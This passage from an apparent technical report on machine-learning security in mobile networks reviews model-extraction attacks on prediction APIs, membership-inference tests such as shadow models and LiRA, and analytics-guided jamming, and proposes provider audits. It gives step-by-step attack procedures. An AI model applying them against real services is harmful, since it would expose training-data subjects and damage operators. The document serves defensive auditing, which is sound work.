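Active learning is a way to choose which queries to send to the target. The attacker trains a first surrogate on a small batch of the target's answers, then runs it over a large pool of unlabeled inputs. Suppose the surrogate gives one cell a 97% chance of no congestion and splits another almost evenly between medium and high. The target's answer for the first cell would probably confirm the surrogate's prediction, so the attacker uses its next call on the second cell, adds the answer to the training data, and retrains.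 Running the surrogate over the pool uses none of the attacker's call allowance.

*Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to copy a live text classifier. DatumBox's API labeled passages as subjective or objective, and its free plan allowed 1,000 calls a day. The researchers collected labels for 10,000 tweets, which takes ten days at that rate. They trained a small neural network on half of the tweets and tested it on the other half. The network disagreed with the API on about 13% of the tweets in each class.

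They then started again with 100 training tweets. They scored 2,000 more with the first surrogate and sent the API the 1,007 with the least certain scores. The results of a surrogate trained on all 1,107 tweets differed from the API's on about 19% of test tweets, compared with about 31% for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen tweets.

This comparison can seem more persuasive than it is. Every percentage in it is consistent with a test set of just 74 subjective and 26 objective tweets (14 of 74 is 18.92%, and 5 of 26 is 19.23%). In total, the active surrogate disagreed on 19 of the 100 tweets and the random one on 31. Their separate 95% ranges overlap, at roughly 13% to 28% and 23% to 41%. Among the objective tweets, the active surrogate disagreed on only three fewer than the random one.

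With random selection, disagreement with the API also did not fall between 324 and 1,107 training tweets, which is odd because 5,000 tweets reduced it to 13%. A surrogate that labeled every tweet subjective would have disagreed on 26 of the 100, fewer than the one trained on randomly selected tweets, though it would have got every objective tweet wrong. Finally, the researchers chose the networks' settings to minimize disagreement with the API in their tests, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new data.

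Such figures depend heavily on the details of the attack. In a follow-up, *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) attacked the same API with a different network and half as many word features. This time, a copy trained on 3,000 labels still disagreed with the API on 25.8% of the test tweets. With only 100 real tweets for training, disagreement was 45%. Adding 100 artificial examples, which a second network generated to resemble the real ones, reduced it to 27.4% without any more API calls. With 300 artificial examples, it rose again to 31.8%, probably because many of the artificial labels were wrong. The test set had 500 tweets, so the drop from 45% to 27.4% is too large to be chance.

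Both studies are now mostly of historical interest because the service was small and the networks were simple. But they show that a daily limit mainly slows attackers down, since anyone who can wait can keep collecting.

### What later studies add

Research on model extraction has grown quickly but has not produced a formula that a provider could apply. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current theory cannot determine how extractable a model is under given constraints. Experimental results are also hard to compare because studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and sees. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that no more than 11 shared the same assumptions.

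Most of the experiments in that review used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many used between 10,000 and 50,000. Attacks without any real images often needed millions. Oliynyk and colleagues contrast this with a survey of companies, in which most deployed models could not be queried at all and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. The congestion service's honest customer, however, makes 48,000 calls a day, so an attacker with the same allowance could make as many queries in a day as most published image attacks used. Each call also takes only 20 numbers as input, which is far smaller than an image.

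*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the congestion example. It concerns tabular data, in which each record is a row of numbers or categories. It builds on an earlier attack called Autolycus, which uses the explanations that some services attach to their predictions. One popular type of explanation reveals cut-off values for each feature, which help an attacker choose the next query. Across six datasets and five types of model, the cut-offs raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. Rankings of the most important features gave no consistent advantage.

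However, the cut-offs were quartiles of the data used by the explanation tool and did not depend on the model, so an attacker can calculate similar quartiles from its own records. CUTPURSE does this, then generates varied inputs by mixing and altering those records. Next, it searches between pairs of inputs with different predictions for the point where the prediction changes. Finally, it moves randomly chosen features to the quartile values. On models with continuous features, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than that of Autolycus when the service withheld the cut-offs, and 7 points higher when Autolycus had them.

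The attack assumes that the service returns probabilities, that the attacker has some inputs from the same field, and that the surrogate is the same type of model as the target. A rival operator with its own account on the congestion service already meets the first two conditions. It can try to meet the third by fitting several types of model to the same stored answers, which requires no extra calls. An attacker can identify a target language model more directly. *From Models to Services* describes a tool, LLMmap, that distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

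More calls do not always produce a better copy. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) covers graph neural networks, which work on linked items and could represent neighboring cells. In one family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly up to about half of the benchmark's reference budget and then leveled off. Fidelity can even fall with language models. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), two of four methods lost fidelity sharply at 10,000 queries, the largest budget. These results come from other kinds of model, so the provider has to measure how the fidelity of a copied congestion model changes with the number of calls.

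### Copying models inside the radio network

The malicious xApp that Dayaratne and colleagues described could train a surrogate without sending any queries, but they did not try this. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) did so in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*. Their attacker only observes another application's model and trains surrogates on its inputs and decisions. Limiting calls to an endpoint would not stop this, because the target makes those predictions anyway in normal operation. The defense has to come from rules on what data each application may read.

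The experiment used a small 4G/5G network with real radio transmissions, open-source base station software, a near-real-time RIC and a jammer. The target was an xApp that detects interference. One version classifies spectrograms, which are images of signal strength across time and frequency. The attacker observed its decisions on 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with interference, and saw only the labels.

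A second version of the xApp, which is closer to the congestion model, uses four ordinary measurements: signal quality, data rate, error rate and the transmission scheme in use. After observing 1,455 decisions, the attacker had a surrogate that agreed with the xApp 97.7% of the time. The testbed took a measurement every half second to a second, so 1,455 decisions would take 12 to 24 minutes to collect. In a live network it would probably take longer, because the attacker would have to wait for enough interference or cause it.

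Gajjar and colleagues also copied a power-saving rApp that switches cells on and off. They used 40 days of load data from a city's network and a commercial network emulator. For both the spectrogram xApp and the rApp, they compared five surrogate designs. One had the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker would not normally know. Three were standard image-recognition networks, and the last had a single layer.

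They then tested whether each surrogate could help mislead the target. Using only the surrogate, they computed one small pattern of changes and added it to every input of the target. The table gives the results for the largest change they tried. For the xApp, lower accuracy means a more successful attack, and guessing would give 50%. For the rApp, success means the model chose the specific wrong action the attacker wanted.

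| Surrogate | Agreement with xApp | xApp accuracy under attack | Agreement with rApp | Attack success on rApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own architecture | 98.9% | 35.8% | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 37.3% | 99.4% | 32.4% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 59.1% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 59.8% | 99.6% | 68.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 32.7% |

Fidelity was a poor guide to a surrogate's usefulness for this purpose. ResNet agreed with the xApp on 98.8% of inputs, yet its pattern did less damage than the one from the single-layer network, which agreed on only 62.3%. DenseNet was the best standard design against the xApp and the worst against the rApp. When the researchers instead computed a separate change for each input, ResNet became the most effective of the four designs an outsider could choose, at a moderate size of change. A provider that tests only one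 type of surrogate could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

The agreement figures are slightly optimistic because each is the best result the surrogate reached on its validation data during training. The tasks may also have been easy. The measurement-based xApp had two possible outputs and was right 97.9% of the time. Another model with the same accuracy, trained on correct labels without observing the xApp, would agree with it on at least 95.8% of the same inputs, since each would be wrong on only 2.1% of them. Most of the surrogate's 97.7% agreement could therefore come from learning the task rather than copying the xApp. The attack results are stronger evidence of a security problem, though the application must also be able to alter the target's inputs to carry out such an attack.

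### A test that a provider can run

A provider can measure extraction risk by attacking its own model. It should use a private copy of the endpoint with the same input checks, rounding and output format as the real one, and give the work to people who did not build the model. These testers should receive what a plausible attacker would have, which for the congestion service means the public documentation and measurements from cells outside the training data.

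The provider first picks a call allowance based on its terms of service. One day of honest use is 48,000 calls, and a month is 1.44 million. It should also record the results at smaller budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 calls. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, recommends reporting this curve of fidelity against queries, because a single point doesn't show how quickly the copy improves. Any answers the team uses to tune its surrogates count toward the allowance too.

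The team then tries several attacks at each budget. If the model is simple enough, the team should try to solve for its parameters. It should also train at least a logistic model, a tree-based model and a neural network, with both random and active selection. If the service also offers label access or analytics requests, the team should test each separately. It should repeat every run several times with different random starting points, since one lucky or unlucky run can change the ranking.

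The final comparison should use records that no one used to train or tune either model. Suppose the best surrogate agrees with the target on 1,840 of 2,000 records. Its fidelity is 92%, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000) = 0.012,

or about 1.2 percentage points either way. With 100 test records, the margin would have been 5.3 points. Rare levels are less certain: if only 60 of the 2,000 records have high congestion and the surrogate agrees on 45 of them, the figure for that level is 75%, give or take 11 points.

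These margins assume that the records are independent, but successive readings from one cell are not. Two thousand readings from 20 cells contain much less information than one reading from each of 2,000 cells. The provider can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole cells at random from the test set, recalculating the fidelity each time, and reporting the range that covers 95% of the results.

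The test also needs a model that the team builds without calling the service. A rival operator could train such a model on its own records, which show which cells later became congested. If this independent model agrees with the target on 89% of records and the best surrogate agrees on 92%, the calls gained the attacker three percentage points. If the independent model agrees on only 70%, the endpoint reveals much more. The team should also compare both models' accuracy against actual congestion, because a reseller's customers will judge a copied model by its accuracy.

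Comparing the cost of copying the model with the cost of building an equally accurate one independently shows how much an attacker would save. If the vendor charges $1 for 1,000 calls, a day's allowance costs $48, and the team can add the hours it spent on the surrogate. The cost of building a model independently includes data, computing and staff time. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the price of creating a model from scratch as an open question, so the provider should give a range and state its assumptions. The savings will also differ between attackers. An operator with years of measurements may save little by copying, while a software company with no network of its own could save the entire cost of obtaining the data.

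## Testing whether a model reveals whose data trained it

Unlike model copying, which mainly hurts the model's owner, membership inference hurts the people and companies whose records trained the model. They may never have dealt with the provider and cannot inspect its work.

### What counts as a member

An attacker tries to find out whether the training data included a particular record, subscriber, cell or operator's whole dataset. In the congestion service, a record is 20 measurements of a cell and the congestion level that followed. Knowing that one such record was in the training data is of little use, but knowing that a subscriber's movements were there may reveal which operator the person used, or that they lived in a certain city at the time. Finding that a cell was included shows where the vendor gets its data, and finding an operator's dataset shows that the operator supplies the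 vendor, which their contract may keep confidential.

The attacker needs the candidate's data to test whether the model was trained on it. A rival seldom has another operator's records, so it would have to approximate them with data from its own phones. The small operator in the running example can keep a copy of all 48,000 rows it sends each day, so it could use membership inference to check whether the vendor has trained on them without permission.

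The choice of unit also affects how much evidence the attacker has. Suppose that training on a row raises the model's confidence in the right answer by a tenth of the standard deviation between rows. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members would then catch only 0.14% of members. If the attacker averages 2,500 independent rows from one operator, the random variation shrinks by a factor of √2,500 = 50. The shift is now five times the remaining variation, and the same test catches 97% of members. Rows from one operator resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller, but a model can still expose the company that supplied its training data even when no single record can be reliably detected.

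### Two tests, step by step

A model usually gives more confident answers about its training records than about new ones. The difference is largest in an overfitted model, which has learned patterns in its training records that do not hold for other data. In the simplest test, an attacker sends the endpoint a record whose true congestion level they already know. If the model gives that level a high enough probability, the attacker infers that the record was in the training data.

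To find out what counts as high enough, an attacker can train shadow models, which are models of its own whose training data it knows. A surrogate copies the target's answers, whereas a shadow model copies the way the provider trained the target. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, describe the original shadow-model test, which Shokri and colleagues published in 2017. Against the congestion service it would go like this:

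1. The attacker collects rows from cells like those the vendor probably used.
2. It trains a shadow model on a random half of the rows and keeps the other half out. It repeats this with new random halves, perhaps 10 to 100 times.
3. It runs every shadow model on all the rows. For each answer it notes the four probabilities, the true level and whether that model had trained on the row.
4. It trains a small classifier on these notes to tell members from non-members.
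5. It sends the candidate to the real endpoint and passes the answer to the classifier, which returns a verdict.

This test does not account for how easy each record is to predict. Almost any model will assign a probability near 1 to "none" for an empty cell at three in the morning, whether or not it trained on that row. The classifier will therefore flag many easy rows that were never in the training data.

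The likelihood-ratio test, called LiRA, sets a separate standard for each candidate. The attacker trains some shadow models with the candidate and others without it, and takes a score from each. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, give the usual score, which for the congestion service is

score = ln p(true level) − ln p(likeliest other level).

If the endpoint returns 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20 and the true level was medium, the score is ln 0.60 − ln 0.20 = 1.1. Suppose the shadow models that never saw the row average 0.5, those that trained on it average 1.3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The observed score is 1.5 standard deviations above the non-member average and 0.5 below the member average. The ratio between the heights of the two curves is

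e^((1.5² − 0.5²) / 2) = e^1 = 2.7.

A model that trained on the row is therefore 2.7 times as likely to give this answer as one that did not. For the empty cell, the two curves would nearly overlap, so the ratio would stay close to 1 however high the answer's confidence was.

Both tests need score access, because a caller with label access sees only whether the model was right. If the model is right on 95% of its training rows and 90% of other rows, treating every correct answer as a sign of membership catches 95% of members but also flags 90% of non-members. A caller making an analytics request cannot submit a candidate row, so neither test works directly.

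Training new models for each candidate takes a lot of computation. A version of LiRA that needs less uses only models trained without the candidate, and measures how unusual the target's score would be among theirs. Even this version normally takes 256 shadow models. According to Du and colleagues, one LiRA run on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, can take about six days on a modern graphics processor.

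Their own attack uses ten models. The attacker queries the target on all the records in the attacker's dataset and trains models to match the answers, much as it would train a surrogate. These models represent how the target behaves on records it was not trained on. The attacker then trains each model further on the 100 records per class that the target predicted best, to learn how scores change when a record becomes a member of the training data. A candidate record counts as a member if its score on the target is closer to the average score from the models after this further training than to the average before it. The attack needs less computing but more calls, though an attacker with the honest customer's allowance could label 48,000 rows in a day.

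### Why average accuracy misleads

Early studies mostly reported accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Results from Du and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, show that accuracy can rank attacks badly. A simple test based on the model's error was right 75% of the time, against 67% for the version of LiRA that needs less computation. When each attack was allowed to wrongly flag one non-member in 1,000, the simple test caught 0.00% of members and LiRA caught 2.71%. The simple test gives weak evidence about many records, but the records it ranks as most likely to be members include non-members that the model finds easy to classify.

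Two rates describe an attack better. The true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Someone who acts on a flag needs a further figure, the precision, which is the share of flagged candidates who really are members. If p is the share of members among all candidates, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

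If an attack with an 88% true positive rate and a 12% false positive rate tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members, it flags 88 members and 1,188 of the 9,900 non-members. Only about 7% of the 1,276 people it flags are members. To reach 95% precision with the same true positive rate, the attacker would have to cut the false positive rate to below 0.05%.

The table compares this attack with two results for the ten-model attack on CIFAR-10, each at a different threshold.

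| True positives | False positives | Precision if 1% are members | If 10% are members | If 50% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| 3.42% | 0.1% | 26% | 79% | 97% |
| 1.45% | 0.001% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

The strictest threshold misses more than 98% of members, but the few it flags face a real privacy risk. A provider that looked only at accuracy would consider the attack in the last row harmless. The result in that row is also the least certain, because a false positive rate of 0.001% depends on one or a few false positives in the test.

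The right value of p depends on whose membership is being tested. If an operator with 30% of a country's subscribers trains on all of them, a randomly chosen subscriber in the country has a 30% chance of being a member before any attack. For a business customer that suspects one of two operators of supplying the vendor's training data, p is 50% for each operator. For a model trained on 2,000 volunteers in a city of two million, p is 0.1%, and even the attack in the last row would have a precision of only about 59%.

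### Radio signals

In *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats*, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), who had also worked on the DatumBox copying experiment, applied these tests to wireless networks. They targeted a neural network that a base station uses to recognize authorized devices by their signals. Each transmitter slightly shifts the phase of its signal, and the path to the base station changes the signal's phase and power, so the base station can identify a device by the combined effect.

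Without making any API calls, the attacker in this study listens to the radio channel, notes which devices get service, and trains a surrogate classifier on 1,000 signals of its own. It then uses the surrogate to judge whether a signal it overheard was among the 8,000 that trained the real classifier. Success could help it imitate an authorized device. The attacker and the base station receive each signal over different paths, so the attacker never has the exact record it is testing.

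In numerical tests with three authorized users, the attack correctly classified 88.62% of candidates when the authorized signals were strong, averaged over equal numbers of members and non-members. The true positive rate was 85.71% and the false positive rate 8.48%, so if 1% of candidates were members, the precision would be about 9%. Accuracy fell to 77.01% with weaker signals, to 71.71% when all users had the same phase shift, and to 62.83% when all had the same power. In that last case, the attack flagged more than half of the non-members as members, and its precision at a 1% share of members would be 1.5%, barely better than picking candidates at random.

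Half of the non-member signals came from unauthorized users. The attack could reject many of these by detecting a different device, which the target classifier already does. If it rejected all of them, all its false positives came from the authorized users' other signals, and its false positive rate on those was about 17%. The study is early evidence that radio classifiers can leak information about the devices behind their training data. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could pick out individual training signals in a live network with thousands of devices.

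### Movement

Models that predict where a phone will go next deserve the closest attention because their training data records people's daily movements. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) tests seven such models, from a simple table of transition probabilities to recent neural networks. Two of its three datasets came from mobile networks. One recorded data connections to base stations in Shanghai, and the other recorded calls and texts through cell towers in Shenzhen. The third held positions that a smartphone app had recorded in Japan. The paper divides all three into three-day trajectories with one location every half hour.

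The researchers wanted to separate what a model should learn, such as the habit of commuting, from what it should not retain, such as one person's home and workplace. They described each trajectory by its moves instead of its places and sorted similar ones into 2,000 groups. One central trajectory from each group went into the training set, and the others served as references, with at least 100 for each training trajectory. They then ranked each training trajectory against its references by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model has not memorized its training data, about 10% of training trajectories should rank in the top tenth.

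For a basic recurrent neural network, the actual figures were 21.8% in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 88.9% in the Japanese data. Kouam and colleagues summarize this as strong signs of memorization in up to 85% of training trajectories in some settings. The network's error on new data fell throughout training, which they take as evidence that it had not overfitted.

Two features of the design may have raised these figures. Each training trajectory was the most central in its group, so a model might rank it highly partly because it is typical. The study did not test this by retraining the model without the trajectory and checking whether its rank dropped, as LiRA does. The training set was also small. The Japanese data covers 30,785 locations, and 2,000 trajectories can leave many of them out. A model will assign a low probability to a reference trajectory that passes through locations missing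 from the training set. An operator that trains on millions of trajectories would cover almost every cell, so this effect would largely disappear.

The Shenzhen result is more convincing. That dataset has only 965 locations after filtering, and the network predicted the next location correctly 89.7% of the time, close to the 92.7% of the best model in the study. An average across all users would hide that people there with regular routines were the most exposed, and more so than those who often visited new places.

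Memorization also varied by model. On the Shenzhen data, the most accurate model, a version of a network called DeepMove, was among those that memorized least. The least accurate, a tiny network that got only 32% of its predictions right, memorized most. A provider therefore cannot assume that a small model keeps its training data private, and may not have to give up accuracy to reduce the risk.

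Kouam and colleagues then tested extraction, in which an attacker tries to recover the movements themselves. In one version, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of someone's three days and asks the model to predict the rest. A search keeps the five most likely paths at each half-hour step. If the attacker knows the first 24 hours, 96 steps remain, so the search needs roughly 480 predictions, one hundredth of the honest customer's daily allowance in the congestion example. In another version, the attacker knows only the person's home and looks for the workplace.

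In the Shanghai data, trajectories with stronger signs of memorization were easier to recover in both versions. The link was weaker in the other two datasets, and in some cases there was almost none for workplaces. These correlations do not measure how many people's workplaces an attacker would find within a given number of calls. A model can also guess a person's workplace correctly without having trained on their data, because most people from their suburb work in the same district.

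The extraction attack requires an attacker to give the model an invented history and see the probabilities it returns for many locations. An inference endpoint might allow both, and anyone who has downloaded the model can do both offline. A roaming partner that requests analytics about a device can do neither, although it may receive the device's predicted location as part of the normal service.

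### Counts and demand forecasts

Many network models train on counts, such as the number of devices in a cell each hour, rather than on individual movements. These counts hide individuals less well than one might expect. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Guépin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on hourly counts for groups of 1,000 people. One of its two datasets contained a month of call records from about 500 antenna areas in a Latin American city. Over 720 hours, that gives about 360,000 counts for each group of 1,000 people, so most of the counts are small or zero.

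Earlier attacks of this kind required the real movements of many other people, but this one requires only the published counts and some of the target's own visits. The attacker uses the counts to estimate which places and hours are busy, then invents thousands of plausible people who fit that pattern. The attacker adds up their visits in artificial groups, half of which include the target, and trains a classifier to recognize which groups do. The groups come in pairs that differ by one person, which helps the classifier isolate the target's contribution.

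The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen group with the target than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5. On the exact counts, the attack scored at least 0.99, partly because a count of zero can rule the target out. If the target used a certain antenna at nine o'clock and the table shows nobody there then, the target is not in the group. The AUC was still 0.84 when the publisher had added random noise and hidden all counts of one or less, and the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits.

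Two stronger protections reduced the attack almost to guessing. One hid all counts of five or less, which also removed 99% of the non-zero entries. The other added enough noise to mask a person's whole day rather than just one visit. The study does not report true positives at a low false positive rate, and half of the test groups contained the target, so an AUC of 0.84 could still mean poor precision when members are rare.

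Guan and colleagues attacked published counts, not a model trained on them. Their result applies most directly to analytics services that return past statistics for many cells and hours. The congestion model returns four probabilities instead of the counts it was trained on, which should make the attack harder, but how much harder is unknown.

The closest analogue to the congestion service is a model of taxi demand. *Privacy-Preserved Taxi Demand Prediction System Utilizing Distributed Data* (Ozeki, Yonekura et al., 2024) used about 17,000 trips from five taxi companies in Japan. Its model divides a city into cells about a kilometer wide and predicts low, medium or high demand from the place, the hour and past demand. The attacker sends these inputs to the model and infers membership from the probabilities of the three demand levels, as it would with congestion levels.

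Ozeki and colleagues trained their own system jointly across the companies without pooling the raw data, and found that it performed 40.4% better against the attack than a model trained on raw data. A success rate alone does not show how many non-members the attack flags as members, so it cannot be converted into precision. They also describe the attack as revealing whether a particular passenger's rides were in the training data, but the input is a cell at a certain hour, so a correct verdict shows that the row for that cell and hour was in the training data. It points to a passenger only if the row reflects very few trips and the attacker already knows who took them.

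There is little sound evidence on whether language models tuned on network data reveal whose data trained them. *Pathway to Secure and Trustworthy ZSM for LLMs* (Khowaja, Khuwaja and colleagues, 2024) reports attack success of up to 92% and presents it as a warning for automated network management. However, the models were tuned on public text such as restaurant reviews and news, while the non-members, the text they were not tuned on, came from other collections, including film reviews. A classifier could score well by telling the collections apart, without detecting membership. An audit of a network model would have the same flaw if it took its members from last year's records and its non-members from this year's.

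### The dispute over realism

Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is a weak threat in practice, and that defenses such as differential privacy often reduce accuracy more than the risk justifies. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks on neural network classifiers, which researchers had tested in 61 attack-dataset combinations, and checked the results against four conditions that a realistic attack should meet.

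| Condition | Threshold | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not overfitted | Accuracy on training data at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The target is good enough to deploy | Accuracy within 5% of the best published | 12 of 50 |
| The verdicts are reliable | At least 95% precision when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 |
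| The attack is affordable | Low or moderate cost, so at most one extra model | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions. The dataset in the review that most resembles network data records the places people visited. On that dataset, the original shadow-model attack identified 98% of the training records but also flagged 46.5% of records that weren't used in training. If 1% of the candidate records had been used in training, only 2% of the records it flagged would be correct matches. The target model classified every training record correctly but only 67.3% of new ones. Results like this support the criticism that early studies chose easy targets.

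The first two conditions concern how researchers set up their experiments, so they do not show that deployed models generalize well. A vendor that trains a congestion model on a few hundred cells may well overfit it and still deploy it. A provider that audits its own model can directly measure the gap between its performance on training data and on new data, so it does not need to rely on how well models typically generalize.

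The cost condition is the weakest for network models. Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that trains two or more extra models as expensive, whatever the size of those models. On Purchase, a non-image dataset that researchers often use in these tests, Du and colleagues needed 2.9 hours on one graphics processor for the version of LiRA that needs less computation, and about seven minutes for their own ten-model attack. Both attacks would fail the condition, yet almost anyone could afford to run them. A congestion model with 20 inputs is small, so the time needed to attack it should be closer to these figures than to six days.

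At its strictest setting on CIFAR-10, the ten-model attack also reaches the required precision, with 99% when 10% of candidates are members, but it flags only 1.45% of the members. Du and colleagues trained their targets on part of the available data, which Jebreel and colleagues blame for overfitting in these experiments. Attacks that need less computation therefore weaken the argument that such attacks take too much computation, but they don't settle whether the results apply to realistic targets.

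Jebreel and colleagues also set a condition for the data, based on a paradox. Suppose an attacker knows a few facts about a person and wants to learn another from the training data. If the data covers only part of the population, someone else may fit the same facts, so the attacker cannot be certain. If it covers everyone, the attacker learns nothing new from finding that the person is in it. This argument is strong for facts that many people share, such as age and postcode. It is weaker for movement because, as Guan and colleagues note, few people share the same places and times. The argument also assumes that the attacker needs certainty. A court might, but a stalker or a commercial rival can act on a good guess. Membership can also be sensitive in itself, as Jebreel and colleagues accept, if the model served, for example, the patients of one clinic.

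The Kouam audit meets only some of the four conditions. Its Shenzhen model was accurate and showed no sign of overfitting. But the audit measured how strongly the models' outputs favored their training data and did not run a membership test, so it has no false positive rate or precision. It also considers a harm that the four conditions miss, which is that someone can extract a person's home or workplace from a model without having to prove that the person was in the training data.

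The two sides therefore disagree less about the measurements than about the attacker's resources and goals. The review's conclusion is reasonable for a congestion model trained on rows from thousands of busy cells, where a single subscriber hardly affects any row. It is a poor reason to skip testing a movement model trained on a few thousand people, particularly if API callers can submit invented histories and see the model's output probabilities.

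### An audit that a provider can run

The audit begins before training, when the provider chooses the unit it wants to protect, such as a cell or a subscriber. It then holds some units out of the training data at random, so that members and non-members differ only by chance. It must include or exclude all of a unit's data, whether that is every row for a cell or every trajectory for a subscriber. If the model is already running and no units were held out at random, the provider can train new copies by the same procedure on random subsets of the data and audit those.

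The testers work under the same conditions as in the test for model copying and run at least three attacks: a simple confidence threshold, LiRA, and a method that imitates the target and needs less computation. They choose the thresholds on their shadow models and keep them fixed when attacking the target, because choosing them on the test data would overstate how well the attacks work. To test for an operator's whole dataset, they average the scores over its rows.

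A movement model needs two more tests. First, the team should repeat the reference comparison with copies of the model trained without the trajectories in question, to separate memorization from typical behavior. Second, it should try to extract homes and workplaces within the call allowance, and compare its success for people in the training data with its success for similar people outside it. The common test of planting one artificial trajectory and checking whether the model memorized it is not enough, because Kouam and colleagues found that its result did not reliably match the scores of real users.

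The number of non-members limits what the audit can prove. Suppose the vendor has 20,000 cells and sets aside 4,000. An attack flags 60 of 4,000 member cells and 4 of the 4,000 that the vendor left out, so the true positive rate is 1.5% and the false positive rate 0.1%. If 1% of candidates are members, the precision is

0.01 × 0.015 / (0.01 × 0.015 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 13%.

Four false positives are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.03% to 0.26%, which puts the precision between 6% and 36%. Even with no false positives, a test needs about 3,000 independent non-members to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Neighboring cells are not fully independent, so a test that uses them needs more.

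Testing whether the model reveals a whole operator's data is much harder, because a vendor may have only 40 operators. If the team trains a copy of the model on 20 of them and the attack flags none of the other 20, the false positive rate could still be as high as 14%. Repeating the test with different random halves helps only somewhat, because every split uses the same 40 operators.

Jebreel and colleagues complain that studies often leave out the figures a reader needs to judge them. A provider's audit report can avoid this by stating:

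- the unit, how the team chose members and non-members, and how many there were of each
- the model version, its training date, and its accuracy and average error on training data and on new data
- what the attacker could send, see and know, how many calls it made, and how much computing it used
- the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, with the number of cases behind each figure and its 95% range
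- the precision at several shares of members, with a reason for the share that the provider considers realistic
- the variation between repeated runs, and whether the attacks flagged the same units each time
- separate results for the units most at risk, such as rural cells with few phones and people with fixed routines
- for movement models, how many homes or workplaces the team recovered, for members and for non-members

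If an attack flags the same few cells or people in every run, the provider knows which records to remove or blur before retraining the model. If the flagged cells or people change from run to run, an outsider has less reason to trust any single result. The provider should repeat the audit whenever it retrains on new data, because the old results don't apply to the new model.

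## How answers and endpoints are misused

People could still misuse a congestion service that resisted copying and revealed nothing about its training data. A caller can use correct answers to harm the network or its users. Someone with a stolen credential can call the service. An authorized caller can send requests that take so much work to answer that other customers have to wait.

### Correct answers that help a jammer

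A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out other radio signals. Running one constantly uses power and makes it easier to find, so an attacker would rather transmit only when there is traffic to disrupt. In *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder*, Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could use analytics from the Y1 interface to decide when to jam.

Their testbed had a 4G base station running open-source software, one user device, a near-real-time RIC and a jammer, with real radio transmissions. Open-source controllers did not yet support Y1, so the researchers wrote their own version from the specification. A caller with valid credentials subscribed to readings for the whole cell, such as its data rate and error rate. The caller received an update every second and passed it to the jammer. The readings summarized recent measurements, so the attack did not need a prediction.

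In one experiment, the device received data at a steady rate for about 75% of the time and nothing for the rest. The researchers compared three jammers, one that transmitted whenever Y1 showed traffic, one that transmitted constantly, and one that switched on at random.

| Jammer | Time spent transmitting | Fall in data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 45.4% |
| Guided by Y1 | 73% | 40.5% |
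| Random | 56% | 23.4% |

The guided jammer did about nine tenths as much damage as constant jamming while transmitting for 27% less time. Nearly all of that reduction came from gaps in the traffic, which made up 24.6% of the session. In a cell that is never idle, the same jammer would transmit constantly. The comparison with the random jammer also overstates the benefit of guidance, because the guided jammer transmitted for longer. If damage rises in proportion to transmission time, a random jammer active for 73% of the session would cut the data rate by 31% to 33%, and the analytics would account for a further cut of 7 to 10 percentage points.

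A second experiment varied the traffic and limited how long the jammer could transmit. The guided jammer learned to recognize different levels of traffic and attacked only one of them. When it could transmit for 25% of the session and chose the heaviest traffic, the data rate fell by 18.1%, against 11.9% for random jamming. When it chose the lightest traffic, the rate fell by only 7.5%. With a limit of 10%, the guided and random jammers reduced the rate by almost the same amount, 11.5% and 11.1%. The random jammer's effect also shrank as its limit rose from 10% to 20%, which suggests that these results varied by a few points by chance.

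Ganiyu and colleagues used only cell-level data to avoid exposing individual users. This data was enough for the attack because a jammer disrupts every phone within range, so the attacker needs to know when the cell is busy but not who is using it. However, the testbed had only one device, so the cell's total traffic was that device's traffic. In a cell with hundreds of phones, the total rarely drops to zero, and an attacker could learn little from it about when any particular person was receiving data.

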